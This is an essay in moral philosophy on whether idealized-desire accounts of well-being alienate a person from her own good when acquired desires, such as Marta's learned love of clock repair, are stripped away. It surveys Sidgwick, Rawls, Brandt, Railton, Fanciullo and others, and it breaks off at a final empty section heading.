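# Alienation objections to idealized-desire accounts of a person's good when acquired desires are removed

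## What are idealized-desire accounts, and why correct desires at all?

Idealized-desire accounts of well-being hold that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better, not simply on what she wants now. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. It is separate from moral goodness, since doing the right thing sometimes makes a person's own life go worse.

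Idealized-desire accounts are a form of subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because of her own favourable attitudes. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) emphasizes the word "because". For a subjectivist, the right sort of desire makes a thing beneficial, rather than merely pointing to a benefit that was already there. Objective theories, the main rivals, hold that some things, typically knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she cares about them.

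The simplest form of subjectivism about well-being holds that getting what you want is good for you and failing to get it is bad for you. In the survey *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), Chris Heathwood finds an early version in Hobbes and notes that some writers now regard the desire theory as the dominant view among economists and philosophers. But the most influential versions use corrected desires rather than actual ones. Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, Richard Hare and Peter Railton among those who have developed or endorsed such versions.

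### Where actual desires go wrong

Someone wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. This example comes from crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a 2013 essay on theories of this kind. Nobody would say that she does well by getting what she wants. The problem is her desire to drink from the glass, which depends on a false belief about what is in it. If she learned the truth, she would stop wanting to drink from it but would still want water.

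Sobel has two cases that are harder to trace to a single false belief. In the first, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but she does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. She may know many facts about him but lack an accurate idea of what living with him would be like. In the second, Sobel supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it, but that he has no desire to taste it. Eating some would still benefit him. So a theory based on actual desires wrongly counts the marriage as good for the woman and leaves the pineapple out of Sobel's good.

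Sobel argues that information should be used to correct desires because we want an option as we understand it. If a person misunderstands an option, what she gets is not quite what she wanted. With the facts and the relevant experience, her desires can respond to what the option would really be like. A subjectivist can accept this reasoning because it doesn't require the corrected desires to match a prior list of good things.

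Not everyone agrees that the cases call for correcting desires. Heathwood imagines that he craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The standard response is that he would not want the pie if he knew. He points out that a theory of actual desires can handle the case too, because eating the pie will frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desire to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike. The slice is therefore bad for him all things considered, even if getting it is, taken alone, a small good. This explanation also doesn't need to assume that an informed person would stop craving the pie, which might be false.

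The same accounting covers the bleach case, and probably the marriage case too, given how many of the woman's later desires an unhappy marriage would frustrate. The pineapple case is harder for actual-desire accounts, because Sobel has no desire for pineapple to count when he passes the fruit bowl. A defender of these accounts can reply that he will want the pineapple once he takes a bite, and will then be getting what he wants. That may be true, but the defender is then counting a desire that he doesn't have and will have only if he eats, which already departs somewhat from judging his good by what he wants.

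### The main formulas

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's idea that a man calls whatever he desires good. He narrows this to what a man desires for itself, not as a means, and for himself, not for others. Sidgwick objects that even then the thing desired is only an "apparent good", which may turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating". He therefore considers what the person would desire if he thought he could get it by his own action and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. The forecast must be emotional too, because knowledge alone may not change a desire. A man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him can foresee the after-effects perfectly well, but he does not feel them in advance, so his desire stays more or less as it was.

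That formula considers one object at a time, but an object can be everything a person hoped for and still have ruinous consequences. Sidgwick therefore bases a man's good "on the whole" on what the man would desire *now* if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of all the courses of action open to him.

Sidgwick appeals to what a person would desire now, rather than to whether he later regrets his choice, because some conduct changes what people want. It can lead them to prefer their lesser good, and a man may live out "the life of a contented pig" with no regrets when he might have been something better. The worry that a change in desires can make someone a poor judge of their own good has thus been present since the theory began.

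Sidgwick granted that his formula involves only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no judgment of value. But he thought it closer to common sense to add a dictate of reason, so that a man's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Later writers mostly used the formula without this addition.

John Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), applies Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. He first rules out some plans using what he calls principles of rational choice. For instance, if one plan achieves everything another does and more, the fuller plan is better. Usually several plans remain, none of them better than the rest by these principles. The best plan for a person is the one of these that she would choose with "full deliberative rationality". This means that she has complete and accurate knowledge of her situation,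 makes no errors of reasoning, and has imagined what carrying out each plan would be like. She must also be under no misconception about what she really wants, a condition that does not appear in Sidgwick's formula.

Richard Brandt tried to explain how information affects desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", which tests a desire by repeated, vivid exposure to relevant facts. He called a desire rational if it would survive this test or if the test would produce it. According to James Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt wanted "rationally desired" to take over the role of "good" in ethics. Sidgwick and Rawls had asked what someone in a certain state of knowledge would want, whereas Brandt described a process that may change a person's desires.

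The economist John Harsanyi began from "preference autonomy", the principle, quoted by Heathwood, that the ultimate test of what is good for an individual can only be his own wants and preferences. Since people's wants can be ignorant or careless, Harsanyi looked to the preferences a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest possible care. He added that the person must be "in a state of mind most conducive to rational choice", a condition quoted by crazy88. This excludes preferences that come from a state such as fury, which can affect even someone who knows all the facts and reasons without error.

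In 1986 Peter Railton changed the question put to the informed person from what she wants for herself to what she would want her actual self to want if she were to find herself in that self's condition and circumstances. The answers can differ because, for example, she already has all the information there is, while her actual self may badly need more. On Railton's account, the informed and rational version of a person is an ideal adviser to the actual one. Xuanpu Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, summarizes the idea as the claim that something is good for A if the fully rational and informed A wants the actual A to desire it.

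Railton gives a full-information account, in which the improved condition is complete and vivid knowledge of oneself and one's options. According to Sobel, the influential theories have generally gravitated toward this form.

None of these formulas requires the person to want worthwhile things. Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* uses him as an example of someone whose desire might persist even when he is informed. He accepts that no one is interested and that the results are of no use, and he makes no logical error, but he still wants to count. A theorist who dislikes this result can accept it anyway, as many subjectivists do, or can require the idealization to do more than inform the person.

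### Correcting a belief and removing a desire

The effect of information on a desire depends on the kind of desire. Heathwood describes someone who wants it to snow in the mountains only because she is going there to ski. Her desire is instrumental, meaning that she wants the snow as a means to something else. If she has to cancel the trip and it snows anyway, the snow doesn't benefit her. Desire theorists usually conclude that only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, count toward a person's good. Sennett reports that Brandt tested whether a desire is intrinsic by asking whether it persists when the person puts aside all thoughts of the thing's probable consequences. The distinction is not always clear. A father who wants to see straight A's on his son's report card does seem to benefit when he sees them, even though Heathwood allows that his desire might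 be merely instrumental.

Some intrinsic desires are also acquired, meaning that the person has them through learning, often for something she first wanted as a means. Rawls observes that choosing an occupation leads a person in time to a definite pattern of wants, some peculiar to her and some typical of the trade. Calling a desire acquired describes its history but leaves open whether it rests on a mistake and how much it now matters to her.

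Warning the thirsty woman about the bleach is a modest correction because it changes her belief but not her aims. She stops wanting that glass because all she wanted was water. Donald Hubin allows for this kind of advice in *Irrational Desires*. On his account, we sometimes judge an action by the agent's own wants and beliefs, however mistaken those beliefs are, but often we make a hybrid judgment that takes her wants as given and corrects her beliefs.

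An intrinsic desire may not rest on a false belief, in which case it can only be removed by acting on the desire itself. It might fade as the person dwells on the facts, as Brandt expected some desires to do, or the theorist might exclude it from the idealized self because of how it arose. Below, "stripping" means removing acquired desires in either of these ways.

Rawls notes that an aim may lose its hold on a person when she discovers that it came from an overgeneralization, an accidental association or an overreaction to earlier deprivation. But he does not think that a bad origin disqualifies a desire. The desire may still fit into a rational plan and even greatly improve it, in which case he says it is perfectly rational. An account that removes desires because of their origin alone is therefore stricter than his.

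Suppose Marta began repairing clocks for pay. The pay stopped, and she now repairs them for their own sake.

Unlike the woman with the glass, Marta is well informed about what she wants. She knows that nobody pays her any more, and she knows what the work is like because she does it. Her desire to mend clocks is intrinsic by Brandt's test, because she would still want to mend a clock if she set aside everything that might come of it. The desire is also acquired, since she developed it through working for money.

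Suppose we give Marta the facts she lacks about herself and the other lives open to her. She may want to repair clocks as much as before, in which case an idealized-desire account counts the repairs as part of her good, as she presumably does already. Or she may learn that the work is ruining her eyesight and want to do less of it, while still loving it as much. Neither outcome is troubling, but stripping away the desire is. The desire may fade as she goes over how it began, or the theorist may exclude it because it started as a desire for a means. Either way, the idealized Marta is well informed but feels nothing in particular when she looks at a broken clock, and on an idealized-desire account her wants settle what is good for the actual Marta at the workbench.

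The idealized Marta no longer cares about clocks. Whose good does she describe?

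## How would learned desires be removed?

New information might not make Marta stop caring about clocks, since she already knows that nobody pays her. Richard Brandt thought that information could still remove a desire if a person dwelt on it in the right way, and he spent almost a hundred pages of *A Theory of the Good and the Right* on the psychology behind this idea. According to Sennett, Brandt started from therapists who changed their patients' behaviour partly by confronting them with facts and logic. Brandt reasoned that if the patients acted differently afterwards, the facts must have changed what they wanted.

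### The procedure

Hubin gives the example of someone who wants children and repeatedly pictures the dirty diapers, sleepless nights and endless squabbles, though he grants that there are also considerations in favor of having children. Brandt calls the desire irrational if it would fade under this treatment.

Brandt says the person should repeatedly represent the relevant information to herself, in an "ideally vivid" way and at an appropriate time, presumably when the desire is active. The woman with the glass of bleach needs to hear the truth only once, but Brandt asked for repetition because he thought that conditioning had produced many intrinsic desires, and a single hearing won't undo conditioning. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of a longer book on rationality, describes the kind of learning he had in mind. A child links two things because they happened together,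 and the link then spreads to similar things. The adult weakens the link by training herself to notice the differences between things she used to treat as the same.

Brandt called the process "value-free reflection", and he excluded several influences that could bring someone else's values into the result: anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside reward or punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. So a therapist may tell Marta what close work does to her eyes, but may not call her hobby a waste of a life or pay her to give it up.

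Sennett doubts that Brandt could draw this distinction. Some of the therapies that impressed Brandt combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, on the hypothesis that a relaxed patient takes in information more readily. If so, their success doesn't show that the facts would work alone. Sennett also asks why vividness, repetition and good timing should count as purely cognitive when relaxation doesn't, since nobody needs them to appreciate a fact when forming a belief. Vividness also varies in form, and a film of a slaughterhouse and a paragraph about one may convey the same facts but affect a person's appetite differently.

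Brandt's notion of relevant information also has a problem. On Piper's reading, he counts information as relevant to a desire only if it causally affects desires. She imagines wanting alcoholic oblivion and reading in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If the article doesn't change her desire, it isn't relevant on this account, however pertinent it seems to everyone else, and so nobody can accuse her of ignoring relevant facts.

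In his 1979 book, Brandt makes a desire's rationality depend on the person who has it, so the same craving can be rational in one sister, because it would survive the therapy, and irrational in the other. He calls a desire irrational if it "cannot survive compatibly with clear and repeated judgements about ...". In an earlier paper, *Rational Desires*, he had defined irrational desires and called all others rational, explaining that he didn't mean it would be irrational to lack a rational desire.

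Brandt's definition leaves no room for desires that are neither rational nor irrational, and Sennett finds no argument for leaving them out. He suggests calling a desire irrational if the therapy would alter it, rational if the therapy would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the therapy would have no effect on it. Many ordinary tastes would probably be non-rational in this sense, though they all count as rational on Brandt's definition because they survive the therapy.

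### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt singled out four kinds of intrinsic desire as mistaken. The examples below are illustrations, except where they come from Piper.

Some desires depend on false beliefs. A boy who thinks his father admired soldiers may grow up wanting to be a soldier for its own sake, and then find out that his father couldn't stand them. His desire is now intrinsic, but the discovery might still remove it.

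In other cases, culture artificially arouses a desire or aversion in someone who has no experience of its object. A girl whose relatives wince whenever anyone mentions plumbing may come to dislike the idea of being a plumber without having done any plumbing.

People also generalize from untypical cases. Piper describes a child whose parents disapproved of play or punished it, and who becomes a joyless adult, averse to relaxation and humour. The adult treats a peculiarity of one household as if it were true of play in general.

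Finally, early deprivation can exaggerate a desire, as when someone who was poor as a child wants far more money than he could ever use. (Deprivation can also have the opposite effect, producing adaptive preferences such as contentment with very little.) It is less clear that Brandt's treatment would cure an exaggerated desire, since a man who often and vividly recalls his childhood poverty may end up wanting money even more.

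Marta's desire does not fit any of these kinds well. She holds no false belief about clocks, she learned to like repairing them by repairing them, and she was not deprived. Her desire comes closest to generalization, because her liking developed in paid work and carried over to unpaid work. But it would be odd to call the paid repairs untypical, since for years they were the only kind she did. Even if her desire did belong to one of the four kinds, that alone would not make it irrational on Brandt's definition, which depends on whether the desire would survive the therapy.

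### Marta and the woman who wants to turn on taps

Hubin imagines a person who has so often turned on a tap and then enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. He uses her to show that a desire can be basic (roughly, intrinsic) even though another desire caused it. Whether a desire is basic depends on how it relates to her other desires and beliefs now.

She is also a good subject for Brandt's test. She would repeatedly and vividly picture turning on a tap and getting no drink. If the exercise works, it does so by weakening the link between turning the handle and the pleasure that used to follow, not by correcting a belief, since she already believes that this can happen. If that link is all that sustains her desire, the desire should fade, and Brandt would call it irrational.

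Now suppose she has come to enjoy turning on taps. She likes the squeak of the handle and the rush of the water. Her enjoyment is then one of the facts she must represent to herself, and every tap she turns reinforces the desire. The desire would probably survive, although its history is the same as before.

Marta could be like either version of this woman. If her wish to mend clocks is only a leftover from being paid, repeatedly imagining unpaid afternoons of repair may remove it. If she enjoys the moment when a stopped clock starts to tick, she will probably go on wanting to repair clocks. She has also already been through something like the test by repairing clocks without pay, which is arguably better exposure than imagining it. If the link with money were all that kept her going, those repairs should have ended the desire by now.

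Conditioning may itself have produced Marta's enjoyment. She might never have liked the ticking if it hadn't once meant that a customer would pay. Brandt's test covers learned dispositions to enjoy things as well as learned desires, so her enjoyment could in principle fade too. But as long as she enjoys the ticking, her desire has support that doesn't depend on the old link with pay.

### Desires too firmly learned to lose

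Some desires would survive any amount of therapy. Brandt wrote that a desire may resist extinction because the person learned it so firmly at an early age, and that it then qualifies as rational by his definition. He admitted that this "may be surprising".

Sennett thinks Brandt's definition of rational desire is a serious mistake. He describes a man who eats compulsively although he is fully aware of the danger, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If knowing the facts doesn't remove these desires, they are rational on that definition. A defender could say that neither man really appreciates the facts, but Sennett replies that this is at best speculation and at worst assumes what the defender needs to prove.

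The test therefore measures how well a desire resists extinction, not how much it matters to the person. A horror of custard acquired at the age of three might survive every session, while a love of clocks that fills someone's week might be extinguished easily. Brandt's definition would then keep the horror of custard and discard the love of clocks.

Brandt also worried about removing too much. Almost any learned response rests on some resemblance between the present object and the one the person first learned to like, and one can always dwell on the differences. If a desire were irrational whenever it could conceivably weaken in this way, he wrote, then a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness would be irrational, along with "virtually all learned likes and desires". He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent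 that repeated reminders "would actually diminish it".

Piper replies, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that this is no distinction, because the word "would" already concerns an imagined situation. She thinks Brandt has merely contrasted one conceivable extinction with another. That doesn't seem to follow. We can conceive of a gold ring dissolving in water, but it would not dissolve if we dropped it in, whereas a sugar cube would. Brandt can likewise distinguish desires that would be extinguished from desires whose extinction is merely conceivable.

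Piper's other point is harder to answer. If a desire's rationality depends on what repeated reminders actually do to it, a philosopher can't say which desires are rational before seeing the evidence. She notes that Brandt needed to say this in advance, because he wanted to defend the claim that benevolent desires are rational.

### Do learned likings fade?

Psychologists have studied something close to the learning that Brandt described. In evaluative conditioning, a person comes to like or dislike a neutral thing because it has appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. In an extinction procedure, the experimenter then repeatedly shows the once-neutral thing alone to see whether the acquired liking goes away.

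In an early study, *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988) found that an extinction procedure had no effect on acquired likings, which were still there two months later. The larger body of evidence is more mixed. In *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) pooled 214 studies and found that pairing changed liking by an average of 0.52 standard deviations, usually regarded as a medium-sized effect. The effect was smaller after extinction than just after the pairings, so acquired likings do seem to fade somewhat.

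It is less clear what extinction changes. In *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction?*, Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015) ran three experiments with 784 participants. They asked people how much they liked each item and also used a priming task, which infers liking from how a glimpse of the item affects a person's next response. Extinction reduced reported liking only when people had already rated the items before the extinction phase, and it had no effect on the priming measure. The researchers concluded that extinction had changed how people arrived at their ratings but not their underlying evaluation.

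*Testing the judgment-related account for the extinction of evaluative conditioning* (2020) reports two larger experiments, with 2,181 participants in total, that partly support this. The researchers used a different indirect measure, the Implicit Association Test, and again found no extinction on it. But this time people's reported liking fell if they had rated any items beforehand, even ones not used in the conditioning. The researchers therefore think it is still unclear under what conditions reported liking changes.

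Likings seem to outlast the expectations learned with them. In two fear-conditioning experiments reported in *Resistance to extinction in evaluative conditioning*, participants learned to associate a stimulus with an electric shock. When the shocks stopped, the skin response that accompanies expecting a shock died away, but the dislike of the stimulus, measured by priming, did not weaken. Marta's situation is similar, because she stopped expecting money from clocks long ago and still likes them.

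Whether a learned liking fades also depends on what people attend to. Vanaelst, Spruyt and colleagues, in *Extinction of likes and dislikes*, showed 96 students striped grey patches that differed in the number and slant of their lines. Over 40 trials, one kind of patch always came before a pleasant picture and the other kind before an unpleasant one. The students then saw the patches alone for another 40 trials. Among those told to sort the patches by a visual feature unrelated to the pictures, the learned difference in liking shrank by 0.43 standard deviations. Among those told to judge whether each patch was positive or negative, it didn't shrink. The effect was weaker and statistically uncertain when the researchers measured liking indirectly. Perhaps each new reaction of liking renews the liking. It is unclear which of the two tasks Brandt's procedure more closely resembles, because he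 banned evaluative language, but a person testing her own desire will find it hard not to notice how she feels about its object.

Marta learned her liking by doing something for a reward, whereas most of these participants only looked at things. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* reports seven experiments that included likings people acquired through their own actions. These likings were strong, averaging 1.25 standard deviations. Extinction and attempts to reverse the likings with opposite pairings gave inconsistent results, and in three experiments they strengthened the likings. However, the researchers had designed the procedures mainly to alter another kind of learned liking, and they advise caution about this result.

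These experiments test the mechanism Brandt relied on, in which a learned response weakens when the thing appears without what used to come with it. They don't test cognitive psychotherapy directly. The participants looked at patches and pictures for part of an afternoon, whereas Brandt wanted people to think hard about facts, perhaps for months, and the desires he cared about were much older and stronger than a preference for one grey patch over another. Still, for likings, the mechanism looks weak, and on indirect measures it often seems not to work at all. Attitudes outside the laboratory may be even harder to change. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis of attempts to change attitudes and behaviour by conditioning, found the technique "minimally efficient". If new pairings have so little effect, reflecting on old ones probably doesn't have much more.

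This makes Brandt's procedure less likely to remove most of people's learned desires. But it also means that far more desires qualify as rational than he expected, including many that he regarded as mistaken. Brandt anticipated this kind of problem, saying early in the book that even if his psychological generalizations needed modification, he would at least have shown how to put later theories to the same use. That is a fair defence of the method, but we still don't know which desires an idealized person would lose.

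### Would a desire survive, and should it?

Norman Daniels, whose criticisms Sennett reports, also thought the therapy too weak, because it leaves in place any mistaken desire that facts can't remove. Brandt had ruled out expert treatment, drugs and systematic reward. Daniels suggested a middle way, with stronger techniques for desires that are clearly mistaken. He also suspected that the classical learning theory behind Brandt's account was only part of an adequate theory, and the later experiments give him some support.

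But Daniels's proposal requires someone to decide which desires are clearly mistaken before the treatment begins. Surviving Brandt's therapy can't be the standard, because the desires in question do survive it. Piper's chapter explains why this is awkward for Brandt by distinguishing two readings of his test. On the "democratic" reading, any desire that survives is rational because it survives, whatever its content. On the "elite" reading, a desire survives because the person recognizes that it is rational, and the therapy helps her see this. Brandt chose the democratic reading, which let him avoid judging what people want. Stronger treatment for selected desires would require that judgment.

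Hubin objects to asking whether a desire would survive vivid awareness of the facts, because he thinks what matters is whether it should. Suppose you want to spend your life with someone, but the desire would not survive knowing every thought the person has ever had. Hubin sees no reason to leave, since you will never know those thoughts. He says the same of a man who wants tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he dwelt on where tripe comes from. In both cases the desire would be lost because the person is insecure or squeamish, not because anything is wrong with the desire. Hubin adds that full and vivid awareness of the facts might even trigger an electrochemical state in the brain that wiped out a person's capacity for desire altogether. We would learn nothing from this about the desires she had before.

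Brandt could reply that knowledge differs from a blow to the head because it bears on the object of the desire, but Sennett's last criticism makes this harder to defend. Drugs, behaviour modification and psychoanalysis can also change desires, and nobody concludes that desires are supposed to respond to drugs. We can explain why evidence and drugs differ in the case of beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, while a drug changes them only by disrupting the normal process. Brandt needs a similar account for desires, and Sennett finds none. Without one, Brandt hasn't ruled out that presenting facts vividly and repeatedly might also change desires by disrupting the normal process.

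A person may wonder why she should care that the therapy would remove one of her desires. Hubin reports two reasons Brandt gave. People prefer their desires to be rational because they find conflict between what they want and what they know uncomfortable, and irrational desires tend to leave people worse off. Brandt conceded that his argument fails for anyone who is "uninterested in happiness or avoiding dissonance". Hubin takes this to mean that the argument appeals only to what a person already wants. If Marta loses little by mending clocks and feels no conflict about how she came to love it, Brandt has given her no reason to prefer the desires she would have after therapy.

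## What does it mean to be alienated from one's own good?

On an idealized-desire account, the desires Marta would have after therapy may determine what is good for her, even if she has no reason to prefer them. Critics often complain that this would alienate her from her own good. They take the word from Peter Railton, who used it while defending such an account.

In 1986 Railton wrote that a person's intrinsic good must have some connection to what he "would find in some degree compelling or attractive". He thought that any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". In the longer passage that Andrew Alwood quotes in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* (2023), Railton does not make this claim about all normative judgments. A duty might bind a man who feels nothing about it, but it is much stranger to tell him that something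 makes his life better if it could never appeal to him.

Philosophers call this requirement the alienation constraint, or sometimes the resonance constraint. James Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, motivates it with the case of Ann. Her job feels tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative and toxic, and her religion only shames and demeans her. Work, family and religion are good for many people, but it would be wrong to insist that they are intrinsically good for Ann when none of them appeals to her. Most people who write about well-being share this reaction but disagree about what explains it.

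### "At least if he were rational and aware"

Railton says that what is good for a person must connect with what he would find attractive, but he qualifies this with "at least if he were rational and aware".

Railton needed the qualification because, on his own account, something can be good for a person who has never wanted it. Sobel has no desire for pineapple, so a constraint based only on his present desires would prevent pineapple from being good for him. With the qualification, pineapple can be good for him because he would find it attractive if he knew what it was like.

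But the qualification also makes the constraint very easy for an idealized-desire account to meet. It now requires only a link to what a person would find attractive if she were informed and rational. An idealized-desire account provides that link more or less by definition, though an objective theory could fail to. Critics who want to use Railton's remark against idealized-desire accounts therefore have to drop the qualification or require some further link to the person as she is.

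In another passage quoted by Alwood, Railton also claims that the views we would have without our present defects of knowledge or rationality "would induce an internal resonance in us as we now are". This is plausible for the woman with the glass of bleach, who will put it down if she hears that she would refuse it if she knew what was in it. But if Marta hears that she would lose interest in clocks after months of dwelling on how the interest began, she may not care and may carry on working on them.

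### Valuing the thing itself

The best-known precise version of the constraint is Dale Dorsey's, in *Why Should Welfare 'Fit'?* (2017). He observes that virtually everyone finds something plausible in the constraint but that there is surprisingly little reason to believe it, so he tries to supply an argument. His version, which Fanciullo calls the Resonance Constraint, is that something is good for an agent only if she "takes a valuing attitude (of the right sort)" towards that very thing. Ann doesn't value her job, family or religion, so on this version none of them can be good for her.

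The phrase "of the right sort" leaves open whether the person must actually value the thing or whether it is enough that they would value it in improved conditions. The difference matters a great deal when those conditions include the removal of acquired desires.

Fanciullo thinks the Resonance Constraint is too strong on either reading. He imagines someone whose life is full of enjoyment from eating, dancing, reading and playing, but who doesn't value the enjoyment and wouldn't value it in any relevant conditions. If the constraint is true, the enjoyment does this person no good, and the life is no better than one spent staring blankly at a wall, which is hard to believe. It would also mean that a single odd person could refute hedonism, the theory that well-being consists in pleasure or enjoyment. Other theories would face a similar problem, because we can usually imagine someone who doesn't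 value whatever a theory counts as good.

A defender could reply that enjoying something is a way of valuing it. But then "valuing" covers many ordinary feelings, and the constraint is close to the weaker one Fanciullo proposes instead.

Infants, cats and dogs don't seem able to value anything in the sense that Dorsey's constraint requires, yet health and happiness are surely good for them. Some philosophers accept that infants and adults need different theories of well-being. Fanciullo replies that we don't seem to mean something radically different by "good for" when we talk about an infant's health and our own. He suspects that separate theories appeal mainly to people who already accept something like the Resonance Constraint.

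### Having some feeling about it

Fanciullo's replacement is weaker than the original constraint because it requires a feeling instead of a value, and because the feeling need not be about the good thing itself.

He first considers whether motivation alone would be enough and decides it wouldn't. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music and sees nothing good in turning on radios. The man is motivated to do it, but it doesn't seem to benefit him. Ann's job raises the same problem. Something must motivate her to go to the boring meetings, since she goes. If that were enough to connect her with her job, the constraint would no longer rule out the claim that the job is good for her.

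Ann and the man with the radios both lack what Fanciullo calls affective engagement, a positive feeling, however slight. It can be a liking, a pleasure, a mood or a desire that comes with some warmth towards its object. His Engagement Constraint is that a thing is intrinsically good for someone only if her having it involves affective engagement on her part. Infants and dogs can meet this condition, and so can someone who doesn't value friendship but has had plenty of joy and affection from friends. Telling such a person that friendship is good for her may be a little alienating, but Fanciullo finds this tolerable because her good is still connected to what appeals to her.

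The Engagement Constraint still excludes theories on which satisfying any desire is beneficial, because of cases like the man with the radios. It also excludes objective theories that count knowledge as good even for people whom knowledge doesn't engage at all.

It contains no clause about being rational and aware, so it is a more serious test for idealized-desire accounts than Railton's remark. Pineapple passes, because Sobel would enjoy eating it. But a person may get what her idealized self wants for her and feel nothing, as Alwood points out against Railton. For Railton, resonance means desiring something or finding it compelling in idealized conditions, and that doesn't guarantee that the actual person will feel anything good.

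Fanciullo isn't entirely clear about how closely a good thing must be connected with feeling. He sometimes writes that it must "necessitate" engagement. Repairing a clock doesn't necessitate enjoying it, so on that reading only the combination of Marta's repairing and her enjoyment passes. On a looser reading, it is enough that Marta enjoys repairing clocks. The looser reading fits what he writes about Ann, who has a job and a religion that many other people would enjoy.

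Jennifer Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, reaches a similar position by distinguishing goods a person already has from goods she could have. For goods she already has, Hawkins requires a positive response at the time, or a continuing positive attitude such as love for a friend she isn't thinking about. If the person doesn't know about the thing, it must be true that she would respond positively if she did. Hawkins allows no other change to the person, which rules out appealing to how she would respond after losing some of her desires.

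Severe depression is a difficult case for this proposal. If someone can't respond to anything, the proposal implies that her family's love is not intrinsically good for her at present. Hawkins accepts this and thinks it is part of what makes depression so bad. She also thinks the family still has strong reasons to help, because the person could enjoy some goods once she recovers.

Something can be good for a person even if it doesn't attract her now. Hawkins imagines an artist whose bouts of depression contribute to her work. Medication would give her a better life with healthy relationships but would make her less creative. She may know exactly what that life would contain and still not be drawn to it, because she can't identify with the person who would live it. Hawkins thinks the medication could still be the best choice for her. So if an idealized-desire account recommends a life that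 Marta finds unappealing today, that isn't a decisive objection to the account. The recommendation is much harder to defend if Marta would still find that life empty once she was living it.

### Caring about the improved conditions

Connie Rosati, a prominent critic of full-information accounts, proposed a version of the constraint in 1996 that adds a link to the actual person without giving up idealization. She called it two-tier internalism. As Hawkins explains it, something can be good for a person only if it meets two requirements:

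1. If the person were in conditions that made her judgment as good as it could be, and considered her actual situation as one she was about to enter, she would want the thing for her actual self.
2. In ordinary good conditions, the person cares about what she would want in those improved conditions. Ordinary good conditions exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion.

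The second requirement helps with cases like Marta's. Most of us care what we would want if we knew more, so an idealization that only adds information is likely to meet it. It is much less obvious that we care what we would want if we lost our learned desires. Marta may not care at all, while another clock repairer, who suspects that her hobby is only left over from a job she hated, may care very much. On Rosati's view this difference matters, because an idealization that means nothing to a person can't establish what is good for her.

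Hawkins doubts that such an indirect link matters much for goods a person already has. She describes Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure or happiness from writing, sees no value in it, and does it for the money. Hawkins can't imagine what would persuade her that writing is intrinsically good for Samia at that time. If Hawkins is right, the fact that Samia would, in ideal conditions, want to write doesn't make writing intrinsically good for her then, even if she cares about what she would want in those conditions.

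### Is the constraint true?

In *Internalism about a person's good*, Alexander Sarch (2010) argues against the broader idea that something can improve a person's well-being only if she can care about it. Rosati gave five arguments for some form of this idea, and Sarch finds that none of them works. He agrees that two-tier internalism is the best way to formulate the idea but concludes that it is false, because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

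Such an inconsistency might arise for hedonism, for example. Hawkins describes a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. Hedonism implies that pleasure is good for her, but according to two-tier internalism, it can be good for her only if her idealized self would want it for her and she cares about what that self would want. Hedonism guarantees neither condition. A theory built around idealized desires would guarantee the first but not the second, since a person might not care what she would want in the theorist's chosen conditions.

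If Sarch is right, anyone who accepts two-tier internalism has to reject every substantive theory of well-being. It seems more reasonable to give up two-tier internalism, especially if its supporting arguments fail. But the original reaction to Ann would remain, since it doesn't depend on Rosati's arguments. Hawkins suspects that people simply have different intuitions about the constraint, and that those who find it compelling are rarely persuaded by the alleged counterexamples.

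Alwood thinks that talk of "the" constraint conflates several ideas. One is that a person's good must *fit* her, which he considers plausible but too metaphorical to be very useful. Another is that she has *authority* over her good, but objective theorists deny this from the start, so it can't be used to refute them. He accepts a third idea, that nothing can benefit a person if it leaves her *affectively cold*. But he rejects the claim that nothing can benefit her if she is *alienated* from it, because he thinks every theory of well-being has to allow for such benefits.

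Alwood's example is John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John also has ordinary desires, and some of them are satisfied. If a desire theory is true, those satisfactions benefit him, but he sincerely denies this whenever anyone raises the matter, so he is repeatedly wrong about his own good. Alwood counts this as a substantial kind of alienation, and we can construct a similar case for any theory by imagining someone who dogmatically believes a different one.

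The example shows that a person can fail to recognize her own good, but not that her good can fail to appeal to her in any way, since John does want the things in question. Alwood suggests that we could also imagine John's emotions not matching his good. But if getting what he wanted gave John no satisfaction of any kind, many people would stop believing that it benefited him, and Alwood himself holds that nothing can benefit a person if it doesn't appeal to him in any way. So the example is largely consistent with Railton's remark, but it rules out a quick objection to stripping. Marta can't refute the idealized Marta just by disagreeing with her, because she could be mistaken about her own good, as John is.

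### What happens to Marta's clocks?

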